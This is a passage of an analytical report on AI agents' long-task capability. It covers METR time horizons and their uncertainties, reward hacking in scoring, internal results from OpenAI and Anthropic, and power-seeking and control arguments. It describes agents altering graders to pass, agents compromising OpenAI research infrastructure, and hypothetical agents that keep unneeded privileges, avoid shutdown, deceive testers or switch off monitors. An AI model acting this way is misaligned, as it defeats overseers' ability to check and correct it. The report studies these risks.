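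The mismatch may arise because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI system. Suppose a model always succeeds on half of the tasks, whatever their length, and on the other half has a constant failure rate with a 50% time horizon of 37 minutes. It would complete 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of 289-minute tasks, as Opus 4.5 did. The mismatch is therefore compatible with a constant failure rate on any particular task. This is a better explanation than the model recovering from some of its errors, which would help it on long tasks but can't explain the extra failures on short ones.

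METR's results for GPT-5 show a mixture of this kind. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on the same task ended the same way in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, with the success probabilities given by the fitted curve, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases.

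Whether it helps to let an agent try again depends on why it fails. If every attempt at a 289-minute task had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But if the model can do half of the tasks and can't do the others, extra attempts would not raise the success rate.

The choice of curve matters less when the aim is only to rank models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to results on a public collection of mathematical programming problems. The curves gave closely matching rankings and time horizons of the same order of magnitude. The study treats METR's curve as a convenient summary that doesn't explain how a model's reasoning breaks down. The curves differ most on long tasks, where there is the least data to choose between them.

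### How the trend has changed

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR released a revised task collection, Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks and removed 15, and retested 14 of the models. The ranges in the table are METR's 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
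|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 minutes (48–165) | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |

Estimates fell for old models and rose for recent ones, so the trend became steeper. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for the period since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for the period since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Changing the tasks was therefore enough to shorten the estimated doubling time by about 20%.

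METR also moved its tests from its own platform to one built by the UK AI Security Institute, but this change mattered less. On the same original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes on the old platform and 270 on the new one. The difference was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from 122 minutes to 164, but still well within the margin of error.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she already calls her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

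On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task collection, TH2, includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original, as well as more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities have continued to grow exponentially, with a reported doubling time of about 3.6 months.

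At that rate the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven-month doubling time. The growth is slower than in METR's January estimate, which had a doubling time of 89 days. But the figures come from different collections of tasks, and the January figure rests on only a few models, so the difference doesn't mean that progress has slowed.

### Tasks that require judgement

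The exponential growth is in verifiable tasks, where a program can check the result. Developers can train models on these tasks by reinforcement learning, because every attempt produces a reward that takes little compute to calculate. Such training is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear, as when a scientist chooses a research direction. METR's November update therefore included work that requires judgement.

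In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Press accounts differ on how useful the designs were. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same report, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

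The results are what we would expect from how these models learn, but a few tests can't establish how large the gap is. A count of useful designs doesn't show how close the rejected ones came to being useful. Judging an argument also takes little time, so a low score on that task is evidence of weak judgement but almost no evidence about performance on long tasks. Designing an evaluation is closer to the planning this report covers, because a poor choice of what to measure can waste all the work that follows.

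### How much the work costs

A time horizon doesn't measure what a task costs. METR has tried to measure this with an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The idea comes from METR's earlier tests, in which agents did cheap, simple tasks faster than people but fell behind as budgets grew.

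METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements by volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Two of the most active contributors and an AI model each estimated that a one-percent speed-up took roughly 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that comes to about $2,500.

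Six AI models then each worked on an already heavily optimised version of the program, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. METR estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI systems' ideas could be used in principle, though many were unoriginal.

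These numbers rest on one contest and an estimate of human effort that METR calls very uncertain. Still, they measure how well an agent decides what to try next, which a time horizon misses. Such decisions make up much of the work, since the contributors reported spending most of their time on ideas that failed. An agent that can complete a 16-hour programming task with clear instructions may spend thousands of dollars on such a project and gain very little.

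### Too few long tasks

METR can estimate a time horizon well only if the model succeeds on some tasks and fails on enough others. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few remained that could show where its limit was. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been real or a statistical accident.

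METR has responded by adding longer tasks. The January revision raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Opus 4.5, this lowered the upper end of the confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. Having four people attempt each of those 26 would take at least 832 hours of skilled work, and tasks that last weeks would take many times more.

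Gary Marcus disputes the idea that models have outgrown the test. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that Mythos was near the limit only at a 50% success rate, with plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. He considers unreliability the main problem with these systems, and a graph that requires only 50% success doesn't address it. A company is unlikely to let an agent move its payment records if the agent has only a 50% chance of doing it correctly.

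METR replies that a 99% time horizon would need many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short. Faulty tasks would also distort it. If the scoring program wrongly rejected correct answers on 2% of tasks, even a perfect system could score only 98%. METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

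That expectation is reasonable for the rate of growth, but it doesn't address Marcus's point about the level. The 80% time horizon can grow as fast as the 50% horizon and still be much shorter. The gap can also change from one model to the next. The Decoder notes that when Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models.

### How well anyone knows the human times

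METR's curve treats each task's human time as exact, although it may come from a handful of people or from a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons were less stable. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

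The doubling time is stable because an error cancels out when it is the same proportion for every task. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, a rise from four hours to eight becomes a rise from two to four, which is still one doubling. An error that is proportionally larger for longer tasks does not cancel out. Suppose the time horizon appears to rise from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the one-hour tasks are timed correctly but the eight-hour tasks take four hours, the horizon doubled only twice, or once every six months.

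Such an error is possible, because METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. They would finish those tasks faster than the people given easy tasks would have, making the hard tasks look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data. Another source of error is that METR averages only the successful attempts. People who gave up would probably have needed longer than those who finished, and accounting for them raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

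METR thinks its times are, if anything, too long for an expert doing their usual job. Its contractors see each task for the first time, whereas an employee knows the code, the customers and what colleagues have already tried. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. This seems right, but it makes the unit harder to apply. A migration that takes Stripe's own engineers a week might take a newcomer a month, and it's not obvious which figure to compare with a model's time horizon.

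### Clean tasks and messy work

METR has listed several ways its tasks differ from most real work. A program must be able to score them, so they leave little room for value judgements. They involve no other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes this list and argues that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI systems will replace large numbers of workers. He also considers the people METR timed a very small and biased sample.

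The lack of punishment for mistakes in METR's tasks matters most for measuring long-horizon planning. If an agent can undo a bad step and try again, its success is weak evidence that it would have foreseen the danger. Success on these tasks may well depend more on persistence than on foresight.

METR accepts that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when a person judges the work as a whole instead of a program checking it. OpenAI's internal measurements also suggest much shorter horizons in practice. *Research acceleration* (2026), discussed in the next section, estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours in October 2026.

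METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, how long a task takes a person is a poor guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success in video-understanding tasks, and that other researchers found the same across a wide range of paid work.

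Witkin is right that a 16-hour time horizon on these tasks is not a forecast for office work, but he goes too far in dismissing the measurements. Every model gets the same tasks, and a model that completes the eight-hour ones is clearly better at programming than one that fails after ten minutes.

### Whether to count cheating

An agent can get a passing score without doing the task, for example by changing the program that checks its work. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. METR looks for it with language models and keyword searches, then several people review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. In its January revision, METR also altered or removed tasks that made cheating easy.

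Scoring decisions can change the estimate greatly. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower when those runs count as failures than when they count as successes.

The range is so wide partly because the curve is shallow. With a slope like that of Opus 4.5, a model with a time horizon of 11.3 hours has a 50% chance of completing an 11.3-hour task. Its chance on that task would be about 75% if its time horizon were 71 hours and about 86% if it were 270 hours, so a moderate difference in the estimated success rate corresponds to a 24-fold difference in the estimated time horizon.

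Every obvious way to score a run that ends in cheating has a drawback. Counting it as a success overstates the model's ability, since the run doesn't show that the model could do the task. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have done the work properly if the shortcut had been closed. Models may also cheat mostly on tasks that are too hard for them, so leaving these runs out could make the remaining tasks easier than the full collection. For somebody who wants to hand over a task and use the result, counting cheating as failure makes the most sense, because a result obtained that way is useless to them.

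### Is every doubling the same size?

The chart's vertical axis gives every doubling of task length the same height, so a tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's public results for 26 AI models to test whether the two steps are equally large advances.

They replaced log₂ t in the formula with f(log₂ t), where f is a flexible curve that can be steep in some places and almost flat in others but never falls. The same f applies to every model. It converts human time into difficulty for an AI system, and METR's method in effect assumes that f is a straight line. A fuller version also estimates the difficulty of each task and allows tasks from the same family to resemble one another.

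The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. On average, a task that takes a person half an hour was barely harder for these models than one that takes a few minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

To check that they had not just fitted noise, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families into five groups, fitted the curves on four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. Their estimates were more accurate than the straight-line version's on all 12 measures they used. Much of the gain came from models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The estimates for some of these models moved outside METR's original confidence intervals.

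This affects how to read the trend's middle years more than its latest ones. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two years later, had one of about an hour. Frontier models crossed the flat stretch between the two, so part of that 15-fold growth was easier to achieve than it looked. Today's leading models are far past that stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

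Other work supports METR's choice of unit across the full range of tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from which models solved them, and found that a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation. This is compatible with a flat stretch in the middle, because a line can fit well overall and still fit poorly in one region. *BRIDGE* also uses the line to estimate human times for tasks that nobody has timed. This could save a lot of money on long tasks, but it assumes that the line continues beyond the tasks that people have done.

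Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could level off again, or rise sharply, for tasks longer than the roughly 30 hours that the data reach. If it levels off between, say, one week and one month, a model that can complete week-long tasks may soon complete month-long ones, and the chart will show a large jump. If difficulty rises sharply, the chart will show a stall even though models keep improving at the same pace.

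A more general doubt is whether equal steps on any scale could represent equal gains in ability. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on AI benchmarks, argues that scores mostly show which model is better, not how much better. Hours of human work do have a meaning outside the test, since employers pay for them. But they measure what a task is worth to an employer, and there's no reason they should also measure how much more able a system must be to do it.

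### What a 16-hour time horizon means

A 16-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the system can run on its own. The system might finish a 16-hour task much sooner, and an agent might run for days on something simple, such as copying files, without having a long time horizon.

It also does not mean that the system plans 16 hours ahead. The task may contain a hundred small decisions, each depending only on the result of the last. METR gives the typical example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This kind of debugging requires memory, sound judgement about the next step and a willingness to change course, but an agent could do it well without ever looking more than a few steps ahead.

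How long a task takes a person also depends on both the number of steps and their difficulty. A ten-hour task may require one hard idea and a few lines of code, or hundreds of routine edits. A model may fail the first kind because it lacks knowledge and the second because it loses track of what it is doing. To isolate planning, a researcher could give agents pairs of tasks that take people equally long and involve similar work, but differ in how early the decisive choice comes and whether it can be undone. For instance, an agent might carry out the same eight-hour migration with and without a backup of the old database.

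## Evidence from AI systems at work

Some companies now record how their own staff use AI agents and how often the agents succeed. These records include work that METR's tests mostly leave out. Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces are often connected to other tasks, that goals may change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. The success rates are hard to interpret, though, because employees choose which tasks to give an agent, step in when they like, and switch to newer models, any of which can raise the rate. The companies also sell the agents they report on.

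### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI published figures on its own research staff in September and November 2026. According to the first post, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. This could bias the success rate in either direction, because a passed test and a crashed program are both easy to recognise, while a subtly wrong analysis may be excluded as uncertain.

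The September figures count a task as a success even if a person helped. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take four to eight hours. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, so the two sets of success rates are not comparable.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. According to OpenAI, agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks for monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the post, also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. Monitoring can take hours but may be mostly waiting, so a long monitoring task need not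 have many steps that depend on each other.

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were writing code for running models, agents with the success rates above would complete 52% of them. If researchers then delegated more of the difficult coding, so that monitoring made up only 30% of tasks, the same agents would complete 41%.

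People still did most of the high-level planning. In September, OpenAI reported that such planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. Researchers who worked on the last stages of training GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said that all the main ideas they named came from people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Those who worked on the first stage said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

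TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that tasks AI agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

### Naam's case against the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task AI systems can handle at work. At an 80% success rate, he puts the limit at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents and nine minutes for Google's. The Google figure rests on data from a single period, which Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

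Naam compares these figures with predictions based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. A rise of about five points on the index has accompanied a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. The predicted horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its actual figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its actual figure. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, overshot by a factor of more than 100. Naam adds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly than either the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied.

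That slow growth depends partly on the choice of 80%. Both horizons can be roughly calculated from OpenAI's success rates for two groups of tasks, using a curve of the same shape as METR's and assuming that every task in a group has the group's middle length (about 2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 for the other).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
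| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, faster than METR's original seven-month trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are much less reliable because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been one percentage point higher or lower, that month's 80% horizon would have been 9 or 17 minutes. The October figure matches Naam's, but his includes an upward adjustment and this one does not.

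Impossible requests also lower the success rate, as faulty tasks do in METR's tests. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he says the uncertainty in it doesn't change his conclusions much.

Naam acknowledges that METR and the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had expected a gap, because an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If experts were ten times faster, the nine-hour prediction for OpenAI would fall to about 53 minutes of an expert's time, a little over three times Naam's figure. But OpenAI defines task length only as the time a human would take, so it's unclear how much of this correction is justified.

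Human help is another difference. METR's agents work alone from start to finish. OpenAI's November figures are the better comparison because they also exclude help. But researchers may step in because they are in a hurry or have changed their minds, and an agent could then lose credit for a task it would have finished.

METR tests one model at a time, while OpenAI's monthly figures cover whatever models its staff were using. Willison guesses that a steep rise in spending on agents in late July marks when staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also temporarily shut down a service used for training on 20 July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and restricted Astra to more secure environments from 7 August. The shutdown and the restriction may have changed which tasks researchers gave to agents, so the comparison between June and October is not a clean test of progress.

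Naam's main point holds despite these objections. Even after the most generous correction for expert speed, OpenAI's agents fall short of the benchmark prediction at the 80% success rate. His claim that progress is much slower at work than on benchmarks has weaker support, because OpenAI's data also show rapid growth at the 50% success rate.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Naam says that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. But Anthropic let METR examine its internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

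METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to excerpts quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the information METR could see included test scores for unreleased models, internal staff surveys, and data on computing power and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing the other evidence, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but considers that number very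 uncertain.

The estimate compares recent growth with that of an earlier period, when METR acknowledges growth may have been unusually slow. If the earlier growth had been a quarter faster, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that does not rule out other kinds of spending.

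The acceleration came mainly from people working with AI. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions mattered less, though METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as finding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". A research team can therefore move twice as fast even if its agents can't plan a research programme, as long as the agents save enough time on the work people give them.

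In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own gains, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in May about a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, citing the small sample, the framing and earlier research on how poorly people answer such questions.

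IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes a controlled trial from that earlier research, with 16 experienced software developers. The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI tools for. They expected the tools to make them 24% faster. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. The method is still useful because random assignment removes the effect of people choosing which tasks to give to AI. Neither OpenAI's records nor METR's study of Anthropic includes a randomized comparison.

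Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning about Anthropic. The company had the right to remove any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Its staff disagreed about the evidence and were even less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader, less well-defined tasks, according to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

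### A software port and two rejected papers

Individual projects show where agents succeed and fail more clearly than company averages do. In one project, AI agents supervised by one engineer took 11 days to port Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. The port involved 535,496 lines of code, or nearly 49,000 a day. To read them all, the engineer would have had to get through about 100 lines a minute for eight hours a day, so one person could not have checked every line closely.

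A port suits this arrangement because the old program already defines what the new one should do, so developers can give both the same input and compare the results. The old program also supplies much of the plan, since its structure shows which parts exist and how they fit together. The job is therefore strong evidence that agents can carry out a very large amount of checkable work, but weaker evidence that they can decide what to build.

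An agent doing research has no finished version to copy. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. They then gave AI agents the questions, thousands of dollars for model use and computing, and six days to produce a paper on each. The original papers' results were not online and could not have been in the agents' training data. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers.

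The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after that. When the agents reviewed their own drafts, they found many of the problems that the experts later raised, but responded mainly by adding caveats to their existing findings.

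The agents made poor choices early on, noticed signs of trouble and still didn't change their approach. This resembles the failures in YC-Bench, where agents wrote down useful information and didn't act on it, but here the agents faced no simulated clients or artificial rules.

The researchers acknowledge the experiment's limits. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents would fail at such work. The original authors had spent months on their questions, so the comparison doesn't show what people could have done in six days. But lack of time or money doesn't explain why the agents stopped. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

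## What longer planning would mean for safety

An agent that could plan over long periods would be more useful but might be harder to control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others gave the basic reason for this concern years before language models could do long tasks.

An agent that picks its actions by how much they will help it reach a distant goal will usually do better with more money, computing power or access, whatever the goal is. It can't reach the goal if somebody switches it off, and it will stop pursuing the goal if somebody gives it a different one. An agent with almost any goal could therefore gain by acquiring resources, staying in operation and avoiding correction, even if nobody asked it to. These are called *instrumental goals* because they are means to something else. In the database migration, an agent that only has to get every payment record into the new database might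 keep administrator rights it no longer needs, in case a problem comes up later.

The planning horizon matters because acquiring resources usually means giving up reward now for more later. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step, but could spend ten steps earning nothing to acquire resources that would let it earn 2 points per step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, carrying on is worth 10 points and acquiring the resources about 7. With a discount factor of 0.99, carrying on is worth 100 points and acquiring the resources about 181.

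### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered a world with a fixed list of states, each with a reward. An *optimal policy* collects as much reward as possible. They define the *power* of a state, roughly, as the reward per step that an optimal policy could get from that state onward, averaged over many reward functions.

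For example, if each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 0.5 per step on average. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there averages 0.67, and one that can choose among nine averages 0.9. Having more options therefore gives the agent more power, whichever rewards it turns out to have.

The theorem concerns which choices are optimal for most reward functions. In a simple example, an agent can go left to shutdown, a state it can never leave, or go right and settle in any of three other states. The agent maximises its long-run average reward, so it heads for whichever of the four states has the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so going right is optimal in the other 18. If going right led to 999 states instead of three, going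 left would be optimal in only one case in a thousand.

Turner and colleagues keep the rules of the video game Pac-Man but replace the score with other possible reward functions. Most of these make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, because a living player can reach thousands of final states, compared with only one for a dead player. An optimal agent would therefore avoid shutdown in many environments, even without anything like a human survival instinct.

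The result about shutdown assumes that the agent maximises average reward, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. With a discount factor of 0, only the next state counts, so the number of states beyond it makes no difference. For values close to 1, Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that short-sighted optimal policies might still gather power, but only of a kind that is useful in the short term.

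The theorem covers only optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues point out that the policies AI systems learn are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) partly removes this limit by extending the result to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing the decision-maker's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another.

A bigger problem is that "most reward functions" is a count of possibilities, and developers don't pick a reward function at random. Even if a claim holds for 999 of every 1,000 reward functions, we can infer little about the one they chose. And if developers train an agent with rewards for tasks that last hours or days, they give it no direct incentive to prepare for next year.

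*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical study of the theorem, describes power in this sense as an ability to achieve valuable states in the future, which is not the same as power over people. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know when seeking it would disempower anyone else. Seeking power isn't always worthwhile either, since in one of their small examples the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. The theorem is a good reason to look for power-seeking in trained systems, but experiments are needed to find out whether it occurs.

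### Systems that may be impossible to test

Experiments may not settle the question for very capable systems. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues discuss *long-term planning agents*, which choose plans by how well they expect each to serve a goal over a long period. They argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that safety tests of a sufficiently capable one would be either dangerous or uninformative.

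To find out whether an agent would escape human control if it could, a tester has to give it an opportunity to escape. If the opportunity is real, the agent may take it, and the test itself causes the harm. If the opportunity is fake, a sufficiently capable agent may notice and behave well until the test is over, so passing would not show that the agent is safe.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Their proposals include mandatory reporting, so that regulators would know who has these resources.

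This proposal requires a regulator to recognise a "sufficiently capable" agent before anyone has built it, and no existing measure can do that reliably. Time horizons, for example, are already very uncertain for existing models. *Position* (2025) argues that limits on the computing power used in training would miss some agents, because much of an agent's ability can come from computation it does while running. It proposes regulating agents by the length of the action sequences they carry out autonomously. That length would be easier to observe, but mostly after the agent exists, which is too late for the danger that worries Cohen and colleagues.

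Developers can learn a lot from testing agents of intermediate ability. Such an agent may misbehave in a test because it can't tell that it is being watched or doesn't take the observer into account, and it may not be able to do irreparable damage. The argument that tests must be either dangerous or uninformative is much stronger for agents that can reliably recognise a test, but developers may not know when they have built one.

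### Whether failures have a direction

So far the argument has assumed an agent that pursues one goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI models fail that way. The team included researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

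*Bias* is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, as when the model always picks the same wrong answer, and *variance* is the part that changes. *Incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and close to 1 if its failures are unpredictable.

For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues scored each test of the code as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The table shows the calculation for a single test.

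| Share of runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about how the model would behave in situations relevant to AI risk. In all of these, incoherence was higher where models reasoned longer or took more actions.

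Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs of above-average length were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. This doesn't prove that length causes incoherence, because a model may write more when it is unsure. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all but Claude Sonnet 4.

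On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were equally or more incoherent, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, the team trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their ability to head for the right place improved faster than their steadiness along the way.

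Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be safer in one respect, because random errors don't add up to a plan for avoiding shutdown. Random errors are also easier to correct when people can repeat the task. For example, averaging the answers from 32 runs reduces the variance to about 1/32 of a single run's. But averaging doesn't work for a task like deleting old payment records, because the first attempt may destroy them.

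The measure also can't distinguish an accident from an occasional purposeful act. Suppose an agent switches off its monitor in 10% of runs to help it finish the task. The last row of the table applies, so the failure counts as 90% incoherent, even though the agent had a clear aim each time it switched the monitor off. High variance therefore doesn't rule out a consistent wrong goal, although low variance would be a sign of one.

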